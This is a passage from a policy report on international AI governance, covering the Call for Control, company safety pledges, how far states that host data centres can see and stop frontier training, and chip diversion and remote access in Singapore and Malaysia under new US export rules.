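One sentence could turn out to be stronger than its drafters intended. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under their oversight, but the sentence does not specify which nation's authorities. An American company will presumably read this as American authorities, which would mean it promised to obey its own government. If the phrase also covers authorities in countries where the company sells its models, Norway could recognise a standard and ask Anthropic to comply. No court would enforce this, but refusing would be embarrassing.

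### What has happened since

Most of the follow-up so far consists of plans. Urke's *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (2026) reports that Norway was already working on a national strategy for AI safety in October. At a meeting on 6 November, Norway announced that frontier AI safety would be its main priority as chair of Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and that it would use the post to follow up on the Call. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that ministers at the same meeting complained that the region relies too much on a few providers of digital services. This dependence limits what they can demand, because a government that cannot easily switch suppliers will hesitate to shut one out over a failed safety test.

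Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and Britain agreed to share methods for testing advanced models through the UK AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. This may be the most useful result so far, because Norway gets help from one of the few public bodies that test frontier models. However, the two governments state in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreement creates no legal obligations. They also plan to look for AI-enabled defence capabilities to develop together. As the talks on autonomous weapons have shown, a country can seek limits on AI in one forum while pursuing better military AI in another.

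Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). This would put the subject before the United States and China, the two governments that have stayed out. Both are G20 members, but the group decides by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

### The American and Chinese groups

The United States and China have each started an AI grouping. The American one, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 and aims to secure the supply of chips, minerals and computing power. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Neither grouping's main purpose is to control frontier models.

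Singapore took part in the launch of Pax Silica and has also received an invitation from WAICO. The government told parliament in September 2026 that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common position on either group, so Singapore would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and others (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026).

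Delaying lets Singapore keep its relations with both sides open, which it needs to do if it wants to act as a go-between. The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that Washington may not allow this for long. The new chip rules in November also applied to Singapore despite its participation in the American group.

A country can sign the Call without choosing a side, which is probably why it attracted both Australia and South Africa. This neutrality also makes it weak, because its sponsors have nothing comparable to the chips, investment or cheap models that Pax Silica and WAICO can offer their members.

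### Half of a third

About 30 countries have signed the Call, nearly half of the 64 that would make up a third of the UN's members. Six countries joined in the first four days and about four in the next five and a half weeks. At the slower pace, the Call would reach 64 around the General Assembly in September 2027.

A better measure would be the number of governments that require independent testing of frontier models and can punish developers that skip it. With signatures alone, the Call is in the earliest stage of the norm life cycle.

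The Call also lacks both of its critical states, the United States and China. Washington's vote against the UN panel's members suggests that it objects to the forum as well as to particular rules. When Balakrishnan spoke, the two powers were in the early stages of trying to set up their own dialogue on AI safety. Small states may influence any result by having suitable wording ready, as Ireland did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or the two governments may ignore them.

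The position is better for evaluation. Britain stayed out of the Call but signed in Paris, and its institute has the staff and access to test frontier models. Japan and Canada also signed and have their own institutes. These countries can agree on how to test models and share the results without Washington's permission, as long as developers keep giving them access.

### What the companies' signatures are worth

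OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the world's strongest AI developers, and their own government did not sign the Paris declaration. Optimistically, small states and their allies have bypassed the US government and reached the people who decide how frontier models are trained. The companies have reasons to cooperate. They want governments as customers, and they got an endorsement in Paris of clear and predictable regulation. The shutdown promise goes beyond anything in the Call, which suggests that the companies did more than endorse a text that governments had already written.

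On the sceptical reading, the companies signed because they gave up nothing by doing so. No organisation checks whether they comply, and a company that breaks its word faces only bad publicity. OpenAI began disclosing misaligned behaviour in its models on 16 September, before the Call appeared, so further disclosures would not prove that diplomacy caused them. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers stayed out, and a signatory that found the promises burdensome could cite their absence as a reason to stop complying.

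About 20 companies eventually joined the Seoul summit's voluntary commitment to publish safety frameworks, and by METR's count 12 had done so by the end of 2025. The commitment therefore had some effect, at least on what companies published. But publishing a framework is easy compared with stopping a training run or showing a foreign government the results of a failed test.

The best place to look for a difference in 2027 is the public collection of test results that the Paris signatories promised. If it contains only documents that the companies had already published, or if nobody has built it by the end of the year, the sceptics will have been right. The hopeful reading would be much stronger if even one American signatory gave other governments an unfavourable test result, or reported an incident that no outsider had noticed, before any law required it. Reports that the company already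 owes to California or the EU would not count.

A US government request to keep such a finding secret would be an even better test of the Paris declaration. OpenAI has already limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. If a signatory shared a serious finding with the British or Norwegian government against US wishes, the declaration would have changed a developer's conduct in the case that matters most.

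## What control a state gains by hosting data centres

A government can send the police into a data centre on its territory or cut the power, whereas one that has only signed a declaration on AI still has to ask developers for information. The United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control and is also building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. It shares control of the campus's machines with several companies and the US government, so its advantage over Iceland, another signatory, in influencing frontier AI may be smaller than the size of the campus suggests.

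### Who can see, forbid and switch off

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, shows how the parties divide control.

| Party | At Stargate UAE | Can see | Can forbid | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | The Emirates | Power use, building plans, customs papers, and what its courts can obtain | Construction, grid connection, uses that break its laws | The whole site |
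| Owner | G42, an Emirati AI company | Tenants, contracts, power use | New tenants | The site, if it breaks its contracts |
| Cloud operator | Oracle and OpenAI | Each customer's account, chips and hours | Customers and uses that break its terms | One customer or one job |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Orders and requests for support | Sales to a buyer | Updates and repairs (Nvidia says its chips have no kill switch) |
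| Licensing government | United States | Whatever the licence obliges buyers to report | Exports, resale, listed users | Future supplies, and an American operator's services |

The cloud operator has the most precise control, because it can stop one customer's work without disturbing anyone else's. The host state can shut down the whole data centre, but it would have to guess what work it was stopping.

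The Emirates are unusual because the host state's leaders are also owners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Elsewhere the owner is often American. Five US companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

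International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its companies abroad. An American-run data centre in Dublin therefore falls under both Irish and American authority. In 2013 a US court ordered Microsoft to hand over emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and Ireland told the American courts that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, but two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which makes American companies produce data they control wherever they keep it. Ireland still controlled the land and the electricity, but this could no longer keep the emails from American courts.

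### Who runs data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a foreign government could exert power over a data centre through the company that runs it. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", checked the results by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about 360 billion dollars. Few sites publish how many chips they have, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

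| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Same country as the data centre (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects make up nearly half of the total value. Among projects with an identified operator, the American share of value is about three-quarters. The estimated foreign share is about 53 percent, but this counts Chinese companies in China as foreign. Excluding them lowers the figure to about 49 percent.

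Richardson and colleagues then combined their result with an estimate that 54 percent of world capacity is inside the United States. If American companies run 48 percent of the rest, the US government could claim authority over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76 percent of world capacity. This figure is rough because it multiplies a share of capacity by a share of dollars. The word "sovereign" in the search question probably also biased the sample towards projects with government backing. The data end in autumn 2024, before the Gulf deals. The first phase of Stargate UAE alone costs 30 billion dollars, equal to a twelfth of the sample's total value.

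The study is more useful for judging how much choice of operator a host has. American operators accounted for all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator in 26 countries, and Chinese operators accounted for all of it in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both, so few hosts can use competition between them to bargain. Replacing an American operator would not end a host's dependence on the United States, because every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

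Host states can still obstruct projects. About 12 percent of the projects ran into serious trouble such as delays or cancellations, but the figure was 30 percent in Malaysia, 27 percent in Ireland and 25 percent in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the usual cause. The power to delay construction, even by two years, gives a government no say over what customers do once the data centre opens.

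### Where a large model could be trained

Most host states also lack the chips for frontier training. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, listed the 187 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) that the six largest providers ran in October 2023. Thirty countries had regions with Nvidia AI chips, but some had only an older type, better for running finished models than for training. Among countries with fewer than 10 million people, Ireland, Israel and Singapore had chips suited to training, while Switzerland had only the older type. Norway, Finland, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had cloud regions but none of the chips in the census.

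A later census of nine providers by the same team found AI chips in 33 countries and training hardware in 24 of them, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese repost of the census paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines where the data centres are, who owns them and who makes the chips. Only the United States, China and a few European countries pass a test that requires data centres both on a country's own soil and owned by its own cloud companies.

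Even the figure of 24 countries overstates how many could host frontier training. Both censuses record whether a type of chip is available but not how many there are, a number the cloud companies keep secret. Australia, Italy and South Korea all had training chips in 2023, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in any of them.

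### What a host could notice

Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, to train a model in a small country's largest data centre. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in December 2025 and had a capacity of more than 200 megawatts. Nvidia rates chips of that generation at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training, but this calculation uses a more cautious 2 × 10^15. It also assumes 40 percent use, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

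100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days

At 200 megawatts, the run would use about 70 gigawatt-hours over two weeks. That is roughly 5 percent of Ireland's average electricity demand for the same period, so the grid company would notice it.

The pattern of a data centre's power demand can also help to identify training. Training takes long stretches of computing with "relatively predictable power draws", according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), whereas demand from people using a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work and keep demand just as steady. Power readings also don't show whether a site carried out one run of 10^26 operations or ten runs of 10^25, whose model it trained, or what the model learned. Chips that spend much of their time waiting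 may draw almost as much power as chips that work hard, so an estimate of the operations could easily be off by a factor of two. If a developer splits a run between sites in several countries, each host state can measure only the power used on its own territory.

Power data are more useful for ruling sites out. A five-megawatt data centre holds about 2,500 of these chips and would need nearly eight months to reach 10^26 operations at full rated speed, or about 19 months at 40 percent use. A regulator with a small staff could ignore such sites, at least when monitoring frontier training, and concentrate on the few large ones.

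A state can track a data centre's electricity use only if its regulator can read the meter. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want governments to support on-site power, such as solar, for data centres waiting for a grid connection. Grid companies do not measure that electricity, so a host state would have to make metering a condition of the permit.

### What a host could require

The company that rents out the chips has the information that the meter lacks. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, suggest using cloud companies to keep records, verify what developers claim about their computing use and enforce rules. A host could ask for four things:

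- **Customer checks.** The operator confirms who is renting large amounts of computing power and who owns that customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes such checks, mainly with American cloud companies in mind.
- **Reports of large runs.** The operator tells the regulator when one customer's training passes a set size. Timing matters, since the run in the example would pass 10^25 operations after about a day and a half and finish 13 days later. A quarterly report would usually come too late.
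- **Inspection.** Officials compare the chips and usage logs with the reports. Like port inspectors, they would need a right to enter, and they would learn little about whether the model itself is safe.
- **Permit conditions.** The host writes the other duties into the building permit or the power contract, so that breaking them puts the site's operation at risk.

The best time for a host state to set conditions is when a company applies for a permit. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American data centre about 550 million dollars over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A company will therefore probably accept quite a lot of paperwork in return for a quick decision. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track permits for projects that use clean energy or invest in the grid, and a host state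 could also offer them to companies that agree to report large computing runs. Companies would be much less willing to accept a safety review that delayed opening, because even a three-month delay costs about 178 million dollars.

States that host data centres already attach conditions, mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and in 2023 it gave 80 megawatts of new capacity to four operators after a competition that favoured energy efficiency. EU law makes data centres above 500 kilowatts report their energy use once a year, too seldom to reveal a two-week training run. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of European ownership and location for sensitive computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. Other governments now insist on full operational control of cloud services or on majority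 local ownership, CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports. These rules protect the grid or the country's data, and a company could comply with all of them while training a dangerous model.

Cloud companies already offer one tool that a safety regulator could use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), customers can confine their processing to a chosen region and keep the audit logs there. But Anthropic's own setting offered only the United States or the whole world, so a ministry in Singapore that wanted to keep its data in the country would have to use one of the large cloud platforms.

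### What the Gulf states agreed to

The Emirates are the clearest case of a host that has accepted customer checks, and they did so to get American chips. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt campus that G42 would build and run with American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserves the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. It also commits the Emirates to stringent measures against diversion and to stronger customer checks, which the two governments would develop together. According to the Reuters report, the Emirates also agreed, in return for the chips, to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

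On 19 November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuous monitoring, without giving details. The same day, the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, presented the decision as a mark of trust between the UAE and the United States. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes it as part of an American policy of "compute diplomacy".

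An allowance of 35,000 chips is large enough to matter for safety. At the speed and use assumed above, either company could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks. Under the American terms, Washington would learn if the chips reached a Chinese customer, but the terms are meant to control who gets access, not to ensure that anyone tests the models. The reports go to the United States, so an Emirati regulator that wanted to know what OpenAI was doing in Abu Dhabi would need its own rule.

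Much of the planned capacity was still unfinished in late 2026. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were due during the year but were still expected at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. In July, CairoScene's rather promotional *Innovation City Launches UAE's First Sovereign AI Data Centre* reported a separate site with Nvidia B200 chips. In Saudi Arabia, Humain says its plan for more than six gigawatts is on schedule, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the company announced another 84 megawatts in October, including 50 for an unnamed American customer.

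### The attacks of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, days after American and Israeli air strikes began a war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and Iran confirmed that it had targeted the data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Banking and payments suffered outages (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and its Gulf services had not fully recovered by September.

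In a video in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Reuters reported that the Emirati government is now likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country, and is considering underground halls, air defences and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was going as planned.

The attacks weaken the Gulf's main selling point, which was speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to open in the Emirates, the shortest of the ten countries they compared. If the war added a year and a half to that, the Emirates would fall to fourth in the researchers' ranking of attractive locations. Close ties to the United States got the Gulf its chips but also helped make its data centres a target.

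### A seat at the table or a dependent position

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host AI data centres will shape who controls the technology and how people use it. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* claims only that having the machines on its territory lets a government enforce standards and manage access. Lehdonvirta compares countries with large computing capacity to oil producers, whose influence in world affairs far exceeds their size. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues that energy may be such countries' greatest bargaining advantage, and describes the Emirates as a valued partner that bargained well.

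The Emirates gained a place in Stargate as its first foreign partner, and in November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a share in a financing round of 20 to 30 billion dollars. OpenAI might well listen to a large shareholder, but that influence would come from an investment that few other hosts could make. The electricity burden is heavy even for the Emirates, where the full campus could use the equivalent of up to a quarter of present national demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

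One view is that hosting makes a state dependent, because it provides the land and power while others make the decisions. Chatham House warns that a country aligned with a superpower may have to adopt its standards, loses access to the rival's technology and has few options if the superpower changes its mind. It advises hosts to write access guarantees and the conditions for suspension into the agreement. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models in June showed that hosting a data centre does little to secure access to models. If Washington gave OpenAI a similar order, Abu Dhabi could be left with a working data centre and no frontier model to run in it.

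A data centre also gives its host less lasting bargaining power than an oilfield does. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in 1971 that a foreign company loses bargaining power once it has sunk its money into a mine or an oilfield, because it can't take the investment home. The host of a data centre gains similar power when the chips are installed, since they are most of the cost, often billions of dollars, and usually arrive last. But an oil well produces for decades, while a data centre needs new chips every few years, and each generation needs another American licence. A host that seized the building would have no supplier to replace its ageing chips.

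Hosts probably have more influence over how companies run models than over how they train them. People using a model want quick answers, so companies prefer data centres near their users, and the Abu Dhabi campus is within 3,200 kilometres of nearly half of humanity. Training can happen almost anywhere with power and chips, and *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) found that developers tended to train close to home. If a government imposed strict conditions on training, developers would probably move their next run elsewhere, unless other hosts imposed the same conditions.

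## Chip diversion and remote access in South-East Asia

Chinese companies have reached restricted American chips through South-East Asia both by diversion, in which a trading or cloud company buys servers and sends them on, and by remote access to chips that stay in Malaysia or Indonesia. Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose who uses their machines. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

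American law long treated chip diversion and remote access differently. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. Companies had become unsure of this after the Trump administration dropped a broader Biden-era rule, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). But until 19 November 2026, if a Chinese company rented chips that a Malaysian company owned, the deal usually needed no licence. The US government now disputes some of this, though Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)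 calls its new claims about the legality of earlier deals "contestable".

### The fraud cases in Singapore

On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Prosecutors later told the court that the transactions were worth US$390 million. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), the servers came from the American firms Dell and Super Micro, may have contained Nvidia chips, and went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. On 1 July 2026 prosecutors also charged four companies. By then the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million.

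AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that a fifth person, a company director, received 41 charges in November over 917 servers. Police allege that two firms obtained the servers from another Singapore company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. AsiaOne reports that the director is charged with consenting to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that the charges are for consenting to money laundering. Of the other four defendants, three are accused of fraud and money laundering and one of fraud and fraudulent trading, according to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026). EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) puts the total charged so far at five people and six companies.

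None of the charges is for breaking an export control. The Ministry of Home Affairs explains in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but does act against companies that use fraud to get round them. The prosecutions therefore depend on the lie to the supplier. A dealer who told Dell the truth would have committed no fraud, though Dell could not then have lawfully sold the servers.

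AI servers usually hold eight chips, so 917 servers would contain about 7,300. If these chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100, they would need about five months at peak speed, or 13 months at 40 percent of that speed, to perform 10^26 operations. They would be a useful addition for one Chinese laboratory, but OpenAI's site in Abilene has more than ten times as many chips, and newer ones.

### Megaspeed and SpeedMatrix

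Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that US authorities accuse of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its Malaysian arm, SpeedMatrix, rents space in Malaysian data centres. The American and Singaporean governments give different accounts of their investigations.

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says no foreign government asked them to. It also complained that the investigators received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts, Teoh reports. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026) summarises the US agencies' reply. The agencies say their investigation began in 2024, that in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed,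 and that American agents and Singaporean officials carried out a joint check that June. The two accounts are compatible, since the Americans could have taken part in the check without sharing what they knew.

Both governments had been looking at Megaspeed for well over a year when Washington acted in November 2026.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said on 10 November that SpeedMatrix was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether SpeedMatrix's chips had left the country, and that it had never cleared SpeedMatrix or its parent company, Megaspeed, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had seen no indication that the chips had left.

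On 23 November the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Prime Minister Wong said the next day that Singapore's investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The blacklist also covers six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including SpeedMatrix. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia told its data-centre operators not to host or serve any of the seven. Megaspeed has announced an audit of its stock to account for every restricted chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A company-funded audit will probably persuade few people in Washington unless outsiders can check the serial numbers.

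### What the November rule requires

The rule has two main parts. The first covers remote access everywhere in the world, and the second covers sales to particular countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets these terms:

- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide case by case.
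- If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- Data centres that already served them before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they face export restrictions.
- Systems that recommend products or videos to users are exempt.
- Any sale of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The seller must report those exempt sales.

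A country that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American control system.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, counted at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. At peak speed, they would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers anyone renting enough chips to train a frontier model but excludes small customers.

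### Shipments and loans stop

Nvidia went further than the rule required. Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). It is unclear whether the block is temporary or lasting. An executive at a cloud company complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out. Bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

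In Malaysia, banks began pausing financing for new data centres before the rule appeared. By 13 November they had paused about half of all such deals, and bankers expected delays of up to six months, Teoh reports. Shares in YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, fell by an eighth in a week. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, some 123.5 billion ringgit (about 39 billion Singapore dollars).

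Mustaffa quotes one anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project who thinks up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". A property consultant in the same article says investors have become choosier but have not left. Data centres that serve social media and online shops are less exposed. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that Indonesia is still reviewing the likely effects.

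On 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they had no proper records of chip customers in the country (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

### Will, capacity or a gap in the rules

The US government bears most of the blame for remote access. A Malaysian data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company usually broke neither Malaysian nor American law, and a host state cannot fairly be called a weak link for allowing trade that the United States also allowed. Nvidia allowed for this business too, requiring its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of their services, according to Teoh. The estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market is close to that limit.

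Singapore seems willing to act against physical chip diversion, but its law gave it only some of the tools to do so. It began its investigation before the United States had blacklisted anyone, and it has charged 11 people and companies. When the new rule appeared, Singapore defended its reputation as "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A week later, Wong announced that Singapore and the United States were setting up a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls (The Star, 2026, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The government had just restated that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, so this is a considerable step, and it suggests that the licence requirement worked as pressure.

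Malaysia is the harder case. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips that leave the country, but it requires no licence for chips that enter. Exit permits do little good if officials don't know which chips came in, because nobody will notice if some go missing. Malaysia had a reason not to ask, since doing so might have driven away customers in an industry that brought in a third of its new investment. Still, the government didn't use a secrecy law to conceal who the customers were, as an unwilling state might, and it has now asked for their names.

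The United States could have given Malaysia some information about chip importers earlier. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Republican senator Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with cracking down. He asked the department to share information with them, help them identify the real owners of new data-centre companies, and test software that makes chips harder to divert. Thirteen months later Malaysia's minister was still asking who the importers were, so it seems unlikely that much of this help arrived. Nvidia and the server makers know at least their direct buyers, and sharing those lists would take little effort.

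What Malaysia does with the names, and whether it requires data centres to report their largest customers, will be better evidence of its political will than anything so far. American agencies also watched Megaspeed for about two years before blacklisting it, much as they had once watched Khan's nuclear network, so a slow response does not show that a state is a weak link.

### How much computing power is involved

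Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These figures cover all routes, including those outside South-East Asia.

China's lawful supply in 2024 consisted mostly of the H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export controls. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to sell about a million of them that year. The H20 does training arithmetic at roughly 15 percent of the H100's speed, but it is much closer to the H100 at running finished models. Huawei supplies Chinese-made chips. The US official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though Bloomberg later reported a figure nearer 300,000.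 Huawei's 910C has about 80 percent of the H100's speed.

There is no published estimate of how many chips are used through remote access, but a rough calculation is possible for Malaysia. Half of 1.4 gigawatts is 700 megawatts, much of which runs ordinary cloud services. If a fifth of that, 140 megawatts, powers AI chips, it would supply 70,000 chips at the Abilene site's 2 kilowatts per chip, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

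| Source of computing power | Estimate | Equivalent in H100s, for training |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China, 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About the same, if they were of that class |
| Sold lawfully to China, 2024 | About 1 million H20s | About 150,000 |
| Made by Huawei, 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 chips | 160,000 to 240,000 |
| Rented in Malaysia, 2026 | 70,000 newer chips, on the assumption above | About 175,000 |

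These figures come from different years, so they can't be added up. They suggest that smuggling was a substantial part of China's supply in 2024 if the median estimate is right, and a minor part if the low estimate is. Renting, which is legal, could easily have been as large as smuggling, so it is at least as important.

Even China's domestic supply of AI chips depended on diversion. According to the think tank CSIS, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million of the processor dies for Huawei's AI chips, apparently for a company that was buying on Huawei's behalf. Each 910C uses two of these dies, so this episode could have supplied about a million chips, several times the median estimate for smuggling. It happened even though TSMC is the world's most sophisticated chipmaker and Taiwan has a capable government.

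Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let officials approve sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case, which gives China another lawful source of computing power. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers buy. If Washington and Beijing let sales get near that cap, diverted servers in Johor would matter much less.

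The revenue Nvidia books through Singapore is weak evidence of chip diversion. It came to 104 billion dollars in 2025, but the Singapore subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China. In February 2025 a Singapore minister said that Nvidia products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

### Whether export control counts as safety

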